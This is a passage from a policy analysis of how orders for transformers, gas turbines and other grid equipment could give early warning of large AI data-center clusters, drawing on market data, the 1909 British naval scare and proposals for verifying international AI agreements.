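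Other long agreements do name their sites. In September 2023, Hitachi Energy reserved factory capacity for four German converter stations, which connect long-distance direct-current lines to the ordinary grid. The agreement gave all four locations, and Hitachi (2024) announced the resulting orders about 15 months later.

When a supply agreement leaves the destination open, the useful information may come late. Schwartz, in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, explains that some buyers commit to quantities years ahead, giving only basic characteristics such as voltage and capacity, and settle the details with the manufacturer 16 weeks before production starts. If the destination first appears at that point, and the transformer takes another 30 to 60 weeks once production starts (the normal total wait before the pandemic), an observer would learn of the project 46 to 76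 weeks before delivery, less the usual three-month delay. Adding six months for installation gives 1.1 to 1.7 years of warning, slightly less than the site gives. A supply agreement can therefore remove the warning gain even if the buyer has no transformers in stock.

### Utilities' reserves

Schwartz, a consultant at Wood Mackenzie, also says that many American utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small units that typically supply a few houses each, during 2022 and 2023. They then needed fewer new ones, and lead times began to fall. Other transformers were no easier to get. Around 2024, when Schwartz was writing, the average wait was about 75 weeks for pad-mounted distribution transformers and 150 weeks for power transformers and generator step-up transformers.

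Pole-top transformers are of no use to a large cluster. The 500 MW campus would need at least 10,000 of them at a common size of 50 kilovolt-amperes, and they would supply the wrong voltage. But the episode shows that purchases can be a misleading measure of grid construction. Anyone relying on them would have overestimated construction while utilities were filling their warehouses and underestimated it afterward.

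A reserve of large transformers would matter far more. A hypothetical grid company that buys 20,000 MVA of power transformers a year and keeps a tenth of that in reserve would hold 2,000 MVA, or about 13 units of 150 MVA. That is enough for about 1.5 GW, or three campuses like the example, at 1.33 MVA per megawatt, which lets the transformers run at three quarters of their rating.

An observer could try to estimate the reserve by subtracting what the company installs from what it buys. Suppose the company started the year with no reserve, bought 20,000 MVA and installed 18,000 MVA, and the observer knows both amounts to within 5%. The errors are up to 1,000 MVA on purchases and 900 MVA on installations. If they are independent, they combine to about 1,350 MVA:

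√(1,000² + 900²) ≈ 1,350

The estimated reserve is then between 650 and 3,350 MVA, enough for 0.5 to 2.5 GW. The range is wide because the reserve is a small difference between two large numbers. Repeating the calculation each year does not necessarily help, because an observer who consistently missed 5% of installations would overestimate the company's stock by another 900 MVA every year.

Much of a real reserve would not suit a data center, because utilities choose spares to replace particular units on their own networks. A spare for a transmission substation might lower 345 kV to 138 kV, but the campus needs transformers that lower 345 kV to 34.5 kV. Still, a third of the 2,000 MVA would be enough for the 500 MW campus if it had the right voltages.

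Satellite images of storage yards could help check the arithmetic. Large transformers usually stand outdoors, so an analyst could count them and might notice when five left. But the images would not show the transformers' voltages, and utilities often move spares for ordinary reasons. For example, some American utilities pool spares through a company called Grid Assurance, so a transformer may leave one utility's reserve to replace a failed unit at another.

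A utility that gave its spares to a data center would be less able to recover from a transformer failure. It would probably order replacements, but an order for 750 MVA would be less than 4% of the company's yearly purchases. The order would also come too late to warn anyone about the cluster that used the original spares.

### Used turbines and converted jet engines

Long waits for new gas turbines have created a busy market for used ones. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report from November 9, in which a Wood Mackenzie analyst put the average U.S. wait for a new turbine at about six years. The analyst also said delivery talks centered on 2030 and 2031, which is only four to five years away.

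The price difference between used and new turbines is hard to judge. A broker told Reuters that used turbines in good condition sell for $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt and refurbished ones for about $1.3 million. Aurora Energy Research put new turbines at $2 million to $2.5 million. But EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) reports a Wood Mackenzie forecast that new turbines could reach $600 per kilowatt ($0.6 million per megawatt) by the end of 2027. Wood Mackenzie also estimates that turbines make up 20 to 30% of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat to generate more electricity. At that price, the entire plant would cost $2 million to $3 million per megawatt, so the Aurora figure probably covers much more than the turbine.

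In one sale, two used 14.5 MW turbines went for $12.5 million, almost two thirds less than the roughly $35 million new ones would have cost. The buyer also avoided a five-year wait for delivery.

Equipping a large campus this way would be hard, since supplying 500 MW would take about 18 such pairs, not counting spares. The machines would have to suit the site's fuel and electrical frequency, and would preferably be the same model so that crews could use the same parts and procedures. There seems to be no public count of used turbines for sale. Открытые системы's *Дата-центры становятся крупными потребителями газовых турбин* (2026), a Russian account of the Reuters report, adds that industry experts expect the used market to solve only part of the shortage.

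Converted jet engines are available in larger numbers. *Retired jet engines find a second life powering AI data centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that FTAI Aviation has contracts to deliver more than 100 generators in 2027 and 2028. Each uses the core of a CFM56, a common airliner engine, and supplies 23 MW continuously, so together they supply at least 2.3 GW. Another company, ProEnergy, has sold more than 1 GW of 50 MW turbines adapted from jet engines, according to TechSpot.

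The engine cores are second-hand, but the customer still has to order the finished generator and wait for it. ProEnergy announced on April 16, 2026, that it would supply 13 units totaling 650 MW to the data center developer Crusoe by summer 2027. An unnamed cloud company ordered $1.465 billion of FTAI's generators in July, with deliveries to continue through November 2027. Both waits are about 16 months. If installation takes one to six months and an observer learns of the order three months after it is placed, such an order gives 1.2 to 1.6 years of warning. The site gives slightly more warning, 1.8 years.

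The conversion work therefore still involves an order that observers could find, but the order probably wouldn't give earlier warning than the site itself. A used turbine that needs little work could give even less notice. Pope notes that xAI has installed eight converted aircraft turbines in Mississippi. The New York Times identified them from state permits and satellite images. *Центри обробки даних в США задіяли для генерації електроживлення старі реактивні двигуни* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on the same reporting, names ProEnergy as the supplier and the Colossus 2 data center as the user. At 50 MW each, the eight units would supply about 400 MW.

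Airlines and repair companies also want retired jet engines, so not all of them will be available to convert into generators. The British company AerFin bought three CFM56 engines to take apart and found enough usable parts to put one back into service. Counting old airliners in the Arizona desert would therefore overestimate how many generators could be made from their engines.

Heavy demand may also bring back the wait. Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion* described the supply as running out around the end of 2025, with some waits lasting into the 2030s. Crusoe's order a few months later shows that a large buyer could still get delivery in little more than a year. But *Shortage of Turbines Drives Market for Second-Hand Market for AI Data Centers* (Duprey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive described the company's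 capacity for aircraft-derived turbines as "sold out so far". If the converters' queues grow as well, orders for their machines will give more warning than they do now.

### The slowest missing item

A stock of equipment shortens a project only if the builder can also get everything else in time. The table applies this to the grid-connected 500 MW campus, again assuming six months for installation and a three-month delay. All values are in years.

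| Already in store | Slowest item still to order | Lead time | Warning from the order | Gain over the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Power transformers | 2.46 | 2.71 | 0.91 |
| Power transformers | High-voltage breakers | 0.88 to 2.46 | 1.13 to 2.71 | −0.67 to 0.91 |
| Power transformers and high-voltage breakers | Switchgear | 0.85 | 1.10 | −0.70 |

The range for breakers is the rough guess based on Wood Mackenzie's shortage estimates. If breakers take as long as transformers, having transformers in stock doesn't reduce the warning, because the breaker order gives just as much. If breakers take less than a year, stocked transformers alone would remove the gain. An observer who knew that a builder had transformers in stock would therefore learn a lot from finding out whether it also had breakers.

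The expense of holding idle equipment would do little to limit stockpiling for one campus. If the five transformers cost $10 million each, a deliberately high guess, and the owner pays 8% a year for capital, keeping them idle costs $4 million a year. Pacifico Energy's eight turbines, 624 MW in all, would cost about $1.6 billion at $2.5 million per megawatt, and holding them would cost $125 million a year. Both annual holding costs are small compared with the $6 billion of computing that the owner could lose from a year's delay.

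The expense matters more to someone who buys without a definite project. At the same price, 10 GW of turbines would tie up $25 billion and cost $2 billion a year to hold. The buyer would also risk getting the wrong equipment, since the voltages and fuel supply depend on a site it has not chosen. Speculative stockpiling is therefore more plausible for transformers, which cost far less per megawatt, or for a buyer who expects to resell at a profit.

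### Sites that already have power

A builder cannot stockpile grid connections, but it can take over a site that already has one. This often saves years of utility studies and construction, and the transformers may already be in place.

Cryptocurrency mines are the most obvious candidates, since they consist mostly of computers and the equipment to power them. The Energy Information Administration estimated in February 2024 that they used 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity. That is an average of roughly 3 to 10 GW, enough for six to 20 campuses of 500 MW if one could combine the sites. But most mines are much smaller than that, so only some of their capacity would suit a large cluster.

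The conversions can be quick. In June 2024, the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to modify several of its sites to provide about 200 MW for the AI cloud company CoreWeave. It expected the new capacity to start operating in the first half of 2025, within about a year of the agreement.

A cryptocurrency mine still needs substantial work before it can run an AI cluster. Many mines cool their machines with fans in simple sheds, while the densest AI racks need liquid cooling. Miners can also switch off when electricity is expensive, but the owner of a training cluster usually wants steady power and may have to add generators or batteries. These changes require new equipment orders and work that is visible from outside the buildings. But an observer would not see land being cleared or a new substation being built, and the mine's electricity use before the conversion might look much like the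 cluster's afterward.

Such a conversion can be worse for an observer than a stock of transformers because it shortens the warning from the site. Suppose the conversion takes a year and the observer recognizes its purpose halfway through, when new chillers appear. The observer then gets six months of warning from the site, compared with 1.8 years for the new campus. If all the equipment on order has short lead times, there may be no earlier sign.

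Vaughan's *5 Ingenious Hacks That Are Boosting AI Data Centers* lists abandoned industrial sites among the ways AI companies save time. The value of such a site depends heavily on its old power connection. The former appliance factory in Memphis that houses xAI's first Colossus cluster had only the 8 MW substation, so it gave the company a building but very little of the power it needed. A large aluminum smelter would have been a better match because it draws several hundred megawatts, but only a handful of smelters still operate in the United States.

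Developers can also get electricity from a power plant that is already running. Duprey describes the power company Vistra's purchase of Cogentrix, which closed on October 30, 2026. The deal added about 5,500 MW of mostly gas-fired generation for a net price of about $4 billion, or $729 per kilowatt. Duprey says NRG prices older gas plants at about $1,400 per kilowatt but expects to build new ones for about $1,000. Part of that difference may be what buyers will pay to avoid waiting for a new plant.

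Buying an existing power plant does not add to the electricity supply. If a campus took 500 MW from one of Vistra's plants, other customers would need power from elsewhere, and another company might have to order new turbines to supply it. An observer who found that order would see a utility or generating company adding capacity, perhaps in another state and after the cluster had opened.

Existing connections are easier to list in advance than warehouse stocks because power plants, smelters and the largest mines are conspicuous. There are also far fewer sites that can draw 500 MW than empty fields where someone could build a campus. With a baseline list, an observer would know where a cluster could appear without a new transformer order, though not whether one will. A change of owner or new cooling equipment at those sites would then be more informative.

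### The British naval scare of 1909

The British Admiralty faced a similar problem with German battleships. In late 1908, it received reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of its published schedule and was gathering materials for them. The Admiralty feared that if the parts were ready in advance, Germany could finish the ships soon after Britain saw construction begin.

*Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare* (Seligmann 2010) shows that the Admiralty had information about early orders and covert collection of materials, which its officers believed. Politicians and many later historians dismissed the scare as invented or based on rumor.

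The reasoning resembled the argument about transformers. The heavy guns and mountings of a dreadnought, the large new type of battleship at the center of the arms race, took longer to make than its hull. Seligmann recounts that naval intelligence therefore watched the Krupp arms works at Essen, where Germany made most of its heavy guns, as well as the shipyards. British visitors to Krupp saw huge new workshops. By July 1908, the director of naval intelligence expected that guns would soon stop limiting German production, and that Germany could double its output to eight or nine battleships a year.

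That autumn, the British naval attaché in Berlin found that shipyards had received contracts for two ships about six months early and were collecting material. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms company Vickers, went to look in February 1909. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw work on the keel of a large battleship, weeks before the official contract date. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

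Nickel went into both armor and guns, so one could infer from the nickel purchase that Krupp would be busy, but not how many ships would result. A visiting Argentine commission reported that about 100 large guns were nearing completion at Essen and that at least 12 battleships were already under construction. At about a dozen heavy guns per battleship, those ships could have used all the guns. The keel at Danzig was much stronger evidence because it belonged to a particular ship.

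The Admiralty's forecast was badly wrong all the same.

| Estimate | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Earlier British expectation, from the published schedule | At most 13 |
| Forecast with early building | 17 |
| Highest forecast | 21 |
| Actual number | 10 |

The main forecast was 70% too high, and the highest was more than double the actual number. Germany did not reach 21 dreadnoughts until after the First World War began. Britain, which had ordered two under its 1908 budget, ended up ordering eight.

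The reports of early orders were true. In March 1909, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's administration, admitted that two yards had been promised contracts the previous autumn. He said that the navy had wanted a better price and that the Schichau yard had started early to avoid dismissing workers. He still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of April 1. Neither ship entered service early.

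The Admiralty had heard a harmless explanation months before. Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, later wrote that he had told officials there in August 1908 that the yards were starting early to keep their workers employed. Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, repeated almost the same explanation in a letter ten days after they met. Buyers of turbines and transformers now also have harmless reasons to order early, because prices are rising and factory slots are scarce. An early order is therefore weak evidence that the buyer wants to surprise anyone.

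The more serious mistake was to assume that ships begun early would be finished early. The director of naval intelligence thought Germany could complete them in little more than two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. Hasty design changes and late inspections held up the work. So did armor plate, the slowest item, which came almost entirely from one combine that regularly missed its delivery dates. The Admiralty had in effect counted the guns and overlooked the armor. Surviving British intelligence papers show little awareness of either cause of delay.

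This is only one case, and it cannot show how well a deliberate secret stockpile would work, because Tirpitz's account suggests that Germany was not trying to build one. It does show that accurate reports of early purchases can lead to a poor forecast. One British official argued at the time that Germany's intentions mattered less than what it could do when the need arose. That is also a good reason to estimate a builder's holdings as well as count its orders. But such an estimate has to include all the necessary parts, such as armor plate in Germany's case, or breakers for a builder with a yard full of transformers.

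## Will the waits shorten as factories expand?

Waits for large transformers will probably shorten somewhat over the next two or three years. Waits for heavy-duty gas turbines will probably stay at three years or more until about 2030 unless orders fall sharply. An observer who sees an order gets one week less warning for each week the wait shortens.

### What manufacturers are adding

Rystad Energy expects manufacturers worldwide to add nearly 200 GVA of transformer production capacity in 2026 (a GVA is a thousand MVA). They added about 90 GVA in 2025, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, a summary of the same research. But the world's 400 or so plants could already make 4,700 GVA a year, so adding 200 GVA would increase capacity by only about 4%.

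Gas turbine capacity is growing faster. Rystad Energy's *Gas Turbine Report* expects an increase of 36% by 2028, though orders still exceed deliveries. These are the main expansions with dates:

| Manufacturer | Expansion | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer makers worldwide | Nearly 200 GVA of new yearly capacity | 2026 | Rystad Energy |
| Power transformer makers worldwide | Over 10% more capacity than in 2025 | 2028 | Power Peak Digest |
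| Hitachi Energy | $6 billion for factories, with a new American transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia | By 2027 | S&P Global |
| Gas turbine makers worldwide | 36% more capacity | 2028 | Rystad Energy |
| GE Vernova | 24 GW of gas turbines a year, up from 20 GW | 2028 | GE Vernova |
| GE Vernova | 30 GW of gas turbines a year | 2030 | GE Vernova |

Other manufacturers are expanding too. Siemens Energy is among five suppliers whose transformer expansion plans total about $4 billion, and Jaffe reports that the company has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized gas turbines. Mitsubishi plans to double its turbine production. Buyers also have more suppliers to choose from, since Ansaldo has returned to the American market and Doosan has begun to export.

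Some of the money buys existing factories and adds no capacity. GE Vernova agreed in October to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which makes high-voltage grid equipment, and Phillips reports that the deal should close in late 2027. GE Vernova's own grid business had a $42.2 billion equipment backlog at the end of September, or about 2.7 years of work at its revenue of $3.9 billion a quarter. The backlog had grown by 60% in a year and revenue by 51%, so the queue had lengthened slightly.

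Manufacturers must also wait for the equipment they need to expand. A Hitachi Energy executive interviewed for pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) said that machinery for making transformers can take two to four years to procure, especially the specialized systems for large units. Machinery ordered in December 2026 might not arrive until sometime between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Most of the capacity that opens before then must come from expansions that manufacturers have already decided on. New engineers also need training in custom designs, and the electrical steel for transformer cores is scarce. Only one American mill makes it, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026).

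### Two forecasts for transformers

In May 2026, Rystad expected that the longest waits could begin to ease within 12 months. The Johns Hopkins study led by Dvorkin gives a much gloomier forecast, with American shortages of grid equipment starting in 2027 and becoming severe by 2030. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), the full paper, shows that the two forecasts hardly overlap.

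| | Rystad Energy | Yao and Dvorkin |
|---|---|---|
| Region | World, with most detail on Europe and North America | United States |
| Equipment | Power transformers, breakers, switchgear and cables | Transformers of all sizes, plus converters, inverters and backup power supplies |
| Demand | Transmission investment grows 6% a year from 2026 to 2029 | Electricity use grows 1.8% or 2.8% a year, with separate estimates for data centers and electric vehicles |
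| Supply | Factories, their planned expansions and trade | Copper, steel and other materials |
| Result | Longest waits may ease by about May 2027 | Grid transformers fall short only in 2030, and only with high growth |

Rystad's forecast depends more on fuller use of existing factories than on new ones. Rystad Energy's *Transformer procurement strategies evolve to mitigate growing sourcing risks* describes the market as roughly balanced in 2019. Since then, demand for transformers above 10 MVA has risen by 23% and capacity by less than 5%. Restoring the balance would take about 17% more capacity, but the firm expects capacity to grow by a little over 10% by 2028, while demand keeps rising. Most of the relief therefore has to come from factories with room for export orders, which Power Peak Digest places in Turkey, China, South Korea and India. Rystad warns buyers not to assume that the worst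 is over, because new capacity may come slowly.

Yao and Dvorkin gauge production capacity from the materials available to manufacturers, because manufacturers keep most of their capacity data private. They first estimate how much equipment the country needs each year, both to serve new generation and to replace old units. Each new gigawatt of generation requires 5.67 GVA of transformers, since the same power passes through several on its way to the customer. At 66.1 tons of copper and 1,030 tons of steel per GVA, those transformers contain about 375 tons of copper and 5,800 tons of steel. Yao and Dvorkin then compare the material needed for all the equipment with the amount its manufacturers can expect to get, which they estimate as 4.6% of what the wider electrical machinery industry uses.

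In both growth scenarios, copper runs short in 2027, but the supply of grid transformers meets demand through 2029. In the high-growth scenario, the United States needs 739 GVA of grid transformers in 2030 but gets 631.5 GVA, a shortfall of 14.5%. In the moderate-growth scenario, the entire 120 GVA shortfall is in other equipment. Dvorkin told Trapnell that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth in demand, which goes further than the published scenarios. He may have been thinking of a case between the two, or of limits on factories that the model leaves out.

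The overall shortage in the high-growth scenario is larger, at 28.5%, but much of it is in equipment that a gas-powered campus does not need. Converters and inverters for wind, solar and batteries make up 121 of the 270 missing GVA. News reports put the shortage of equipment other than transformers at about 30%, but that seems to be the figure for all equipment, transformers included. The shortage excluding transformers is 78%.

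The shortage for data centers starts earlier. In the moderate scenario, almost half the demand for transformers that serve data centers directly goes unmet in 2027. This is partly because of how the model allocates scarce materials, first in proportion across all types of equipment where possible, then with priority for grid transformers and with data centers and vehicle chargers last. Tuddenham quotes Dvorkin, who expects the real market to work differently: "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium." In that case utilities would wait while AI companies got their equipment, and an observer who relied on the average wait would expect new clusters later than they arrive.

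Several assumptions make the 2030 figures uncertain. Total equipment demand almost doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, when the first shortages appear. The high-growth scenario also assumes that every data center now in advanced planning, and 30% of those in early planning, will be running by 2030. The overall shortage is 28.5% with a 4.6% share of materials, but falls to 21.4% with a 4.99% share and rises to 36.7% with a 4.15% share. The model has no prices, so manufacturers in it cannot outbid other industries for copper.

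The copper figures are also hard to reconcile. Yao and Dvorkin estimate that making this equipment will take about 9,200 tons of copper in 2030, but at the rate they use for copper per unit of capacity, 631.5 GVA of transformers would need almost 42,000 tons. The two figures may measure different things, but the exact size of the shortage still deserves little weight.

A 14.5% shortage would lengthen the average wait in 2030 by only about nine weeks if every buyer who missed out stayed in the queue, because the missing 107 GVA is about nine weeks of production at 631.5 GVA a year. When Yao and Dvorkin tested a trade disruption that cuts materials from less predictable countries by 70%, the transformer shortfall rose to 25%, which would add about 17 weeks. Sensors that let utilities load their existing transformers more heavily could shrink the shortfall to 5%. The model leaves out bottlenecks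 inside the factories, which could make the real delays longer.

Rystad's forecast for 2027 and Yao and Dvorkin's for 2030 could therefore both be right. Other analysts expect something in between. Wood Mackenzie predicts marginal shortages of most transformer types in 2030, according to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. In *Solving the Gridlock*, RMI expects American deficits of grid equipment through at least 2030 and notes that domestic factories met only 20% of the demand for large power transformers in 2025. With so little domestic supply, American buyers depend at least as much on tariffs and foreign factories as on the new plant in Virginia.

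### From backlog to waiting time

Dividing the queue by yearly output gives a simple estimate of the wait. In mid-2026, GE Vernova had a queue of 116 GW and an output of 20 GW a year, which gives 5.8 years. It then forecast a queue of 125 GW at the end of the year, which would take 4.2 years at its planned output of 30 GW a year.

The second figure combines a backlog from 2026 with an output that the company will not reach until 2030, so it is a fair estimate of the wait in 2030 only if new contracts match shipments until then. Estimating the wait for a buyer who signs at the end of 2026 requires following the production plan year by year. GE Vernova now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026, and its plans imply shipments of about 101 GW from 2027 to 2030. The remaining 29 GW would take nearly all of 2031, so the new buyer would wait about five years.

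The wait at the end of 2030 depends on how much the company signs in the four years before. If it signs S gigawatts a year, the backlog will be 130 + 4S − 101 GW, and dividing by 30 gives the wait.

| New contracts per year, 2027 to 2030 | Backlog at the end of 2030 | Wait at 30 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 49 GW | 1.6 years |
| 15 GW | 89 GW | 3.0 years |
| 25 GW | 129 GW | 4.3 years |
| 40 GW | 189 GW | 6.3 years |

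GE Vernova signed agreements for about 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, or about 5.8 GW a month. To cut the wait to 1.6 years, it would have to sign less than about 5.8 GW in each of the next four years.

Weak orders might not shorten the wait even that much, because GE Vernova could scale back its expansion. Jaffe quotes Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, as saying that the increase to 30 GW depends on firming up future orders. If GE Vernova signed 15 GW a year and stopped expanding at 24 GW, the wait at the end of 2030 would be 4.1 years instead of 3.0.

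These figures are only a rough guide. More than half of the gigawatts under contract are reservations that customers may drop. Some customers want late delivery because their sites are not ready, which leaves earlier slots open for others. The total also includes aircraft-derived turbines, which have a separate, shorter queue than heavy-duty ones.

By the same arithmetic, new capacity alone can do little to shorten transformer waits. Orders probably spent about 68 to 98 weeks of the 128-week average wait in the queue. If output rose by 10% and the backlog stayed the same, that time would fall by only six to nine weeks. For a larger drop, new orders would have to fall below output. If they were 15% below, the queue would shorten by about eight weeks a year.

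The average wait fell by ten weeks in one quarter of 2025. If output stayed constant, new orders would have had to fall to about a quarter of production to shorten the queue that fast. The drop more likely reflects changes in the waits manufacturers quoted, which manufacturers won the orders, or the size of the units. Published waits can therefore change much faster than factories can expand.

### How earlier shortages ended

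Distribution transformers are the most recent example. DOE attributes their shortage to pent-up demand after the pandemic, trouble hiring and keeping skilled workers, and a lack of components, electrical steel, aluminum and copper. Around 2024, a Wood Mackenzie consultant put the average U.S. wait for pad-mounted units at about 75 weeks. By early 2025, the wait for three-phase units was 30 weeks.

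A drop of 45 weeks in about a year is too fast for new factories alone to explain. Some of the early causes of the long waits were temporary, and utilities had stockpiled the smallest units. The average wait for three-phase units then rose to 46 weeks in the next quarter. Anyone who had decided in early 2025 that orders no longer gave useful warning would have had to reconsider within months.

The gas turbine market went through a larger boom and collapse around 2000. American power companies rushed to build gas plants, manufacturers sold slots years ahead, and developers traded their places in the queue. Companies added well over 100 GW of gas plants in the first half of the 2000s. But electricity prices fell, Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and lenders withdrew. Developers canceled orders, and some were left with turbines they didn't need.

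Canceled orders ended that queue, and the slump made manufacturers wary of building capacity they might not need. Transformer makers also cut capacity when demand was weak and buyers could get a transformer in months, according to S&P Global. This time, GE Vernova is adding machinery inside existing factories and paying for the work with customers' down payments, which limits its losses if demand collapses again.

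A sharp fall in AI spending could shorten the waits much sooner than the planned factory expansions would. Fewer companies would be building large clusters, but a government or company that still wanted one could get equipment quickly, either by placing a new order or by taking over a canceled one. Equipment orders would therefore give the shortest warning of clusters built during the slump.

### The break-even lead time

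Setting the warning gain, (L + I − Do) − (B − Ds), to zero and solving for L gives the break-even lead time:

L = B − I + Do − Ds

With the 500 MW campus's build time (B), installation time (I) and delays in learning of the order (Do) and the site (Ds), the result is:

L = 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.2 = 1.55 years, or 81 weeks

An order for equipment with a lead time longer than 81 weeks gives earlier warning than the site does, by the number of weeks over 81. This break-even point changes if any of the other quantities change.

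| Change to the example | Break-even lead time |
|---|---|
| None | 81 weeks |
| Build time five months shorter | 59 weeks |
| Build time of 1 year | 29 weeks |
| Build time of 3.6 years | 164 weeks |
| Observer recognizes the site only after a year | 39 weeks |
| Observer learns of the order only after a year | 120 weeks |

If the transformer wait and the build time both fall by five months, the gain stays the same, but the observer has five months less warning in total.

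Waits for most large equipment are still above the break-even point of 81 weeks. In the spring of 2025, the average wait exceeded it by 47 weeks for power transformers and by 62 weeks for generator step-up transformers. More recently, Power Peak Digest reports waits of over 24 months in Europe and North America for transformers of 100 MVA or more, which includes the campus's 150 MVA units. High-voltage breakers take two to three years in the same regions. This figure is firmer than the earlier guess from shortage estimates, and it means that a builder who already has transformers in a yard would usually still have to order breakers early. Medium-voltage switchgear takes 24 to 32 weeks, far below the break-even point.

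These figures are for the usual suppliers. Power Peak Digest reports that the Chinese manufacturer JSHP Transformer has delivered large 765 kV transformers to the United States in about a year, while some American and European factories quote three to six years. An order with a one-year wait gives 1.25 years of warning, while the site gives 1.8. The broker Tarver offers a standard substation unit in 12 to 14 months, which would also give less warning than the site. If a builder accepts such suppliers, the transformer order already provides no earlier warning than the site does.

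It is unclear how many buyers could do this. One manufacturer's fastest deliveries don't show how much more it could make, and an American buyer might face tariffs or security objections to Chinese equipment. But the warning an observer gets depends on the quickest supplier a particular builder can use, and one campus needs only five transformers. Even if the average wait stays above two years for the rest of the decade, the observer might still get no extra warning from that builder's orders.

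### The time that remains without a queue

Even if factories expanded enough to start every order immediately, a transformer would still take the 30 to 60 weeks that were normal before the pandemic. Standard designs could move more orders toward 30 weeks, since manufacturers would have less engineering to do. Yao and Dvorkin recommend standardization because utilities could more easily substitute one transformer for another.

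If lead times returned to a normal 30 to 60 weeks, the transformer order for the campus would give about 10 to 17 months of warning, compared with almost 22 months from the site. The order would no longer give earlier warning than the site, though an observer who had missed the site could still learn of the project from the order.

The minimum lead time for heavy-duty turbines is less certain, but Doosan promised to deliver xAI's first two within 14 and a half months of announcing the contract. If installation takes six months, such an order gives four months less warning than the site does, but it gives eight months more if installation takes the 18 months that GE Vernova expects. Installation time could therefore preserve some of the extra warning from turbine orders even if the queue disappeared.

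## How would a monitoring body use the warning?

Several detailed plans have been published for checking whether countries are keeping an AI agreement. Most of them track chips and make little use of power equipment. Even a monitoring body that could see every equipment order would use the orders mainly to decide where to look next, because an order alone is too ambiguous to act on.

### Orders in the verification proposals

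Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, come closest to proposing that a monitor look at orders. They describe six main layers of verification: security features in AI chips, taps on the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They also list 15 supplementary methods, one of which is information from data center suppliers, both public statements and privately disclosed documents. A transformer manufacturer's order book would fit that description, though they do not single out power equipment.

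A method is on the supplementary list if it is too limited to settle any of the main questions, or if a violator could clearly get around it. The test is strict because the assumed violator is a major government determined to hide what it is doing. Electricity is also rated as only somewhat specific to AI, since an owner can spread chips over many sites. But dodging a weak method may expose a violator to a stronger one. A government that built a data center under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and an employee there might talk. An owner who bought used turbines to avoid a factory order would similarly have to involve brokers and repair crews.

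*How to Catch a GPU* has a table of eight ways to find hidden computing capacity, ranging from satellites and power monitoring to whistleblowers and the tracking of researchers' jobs. The table doesn't include orders for power equipment. The paper mentions sales records as a way to locate facilities, but the discussion that follows is about chips.

Two of the other proposals use power infrastructure as evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests checking a country's declared data centers against information about its grid, since a large connection with no declared user could point to an omission. It discusses the grid itself, not purchases for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, calls for sales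 records for AI chips and servers, but for power it relies on consumption data and satellite images of substations and transmission lines. Under the treaty, inspectors might also visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center.

These two groups disagree about how willingly governments would share such data. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence, while Harack and colleagues regard the structure of the grid as strategically valuable. The second view seems more realistic for equipment records, because a list of a country's large transformers, with their locations and spares, would be very useful to anyone planning to attack its grid.

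An older survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), proposes searching customs records for imports of critical hardware that exceed what declared facilities need. Banks could also flag large purchases of AI hardware. A monitor could extend both methods to electrical transformers, although customs records come late.

### The case for tracking chips

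Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a monitor should follow AI chips from the factory onward and not count on finding secret data centers. Their main concern is distributed training, in which several sites work on the same model. A training run that needs 100,000 H100 chips could use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They think a government could hide a site of that size, which draws about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. By their figure, chips also do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so computing that takes 6 MW now would take about 1.5 MW in three years.

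Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. An inspector visiting a data center wants to know whether it contains AI chips and what they are doing, and many data centers contain none. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to non-AI computing, though that share must have fallen since.

Their third argument is that a monitor would have few companies to watch. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, whereas about 400 plants make power transformers. Heavy-duty gas turbines are more like chips, with only three large manufacturers.

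The case for tracking chips is convincing for small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s could run on about three pad-mounted transformers, the kind ordinary commercial buildings use, and nobody could pick out that order among thousands of others. Random inspections may work better for the smallest clusters. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 130 clusters of 16 chips, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 American sites could hide one. Inspecting fewer than 3,000 of these sites at random each year would be enough to give a monitor a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, if inspectors never missed a cluster at a site they visited.

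Scher and Thiergart do not think monitors should ignore buildings. They expect an agreement to benefit from watching both data center construction and chips.

### What orders would add

The strongest argument for watching equipment orders is that they can come before both the chips and the building. In the campus calendar, the buyer orders transformers three years before the opening. Builders have good reason to buy chips late, so chip records might show nothing unusual for another two years.

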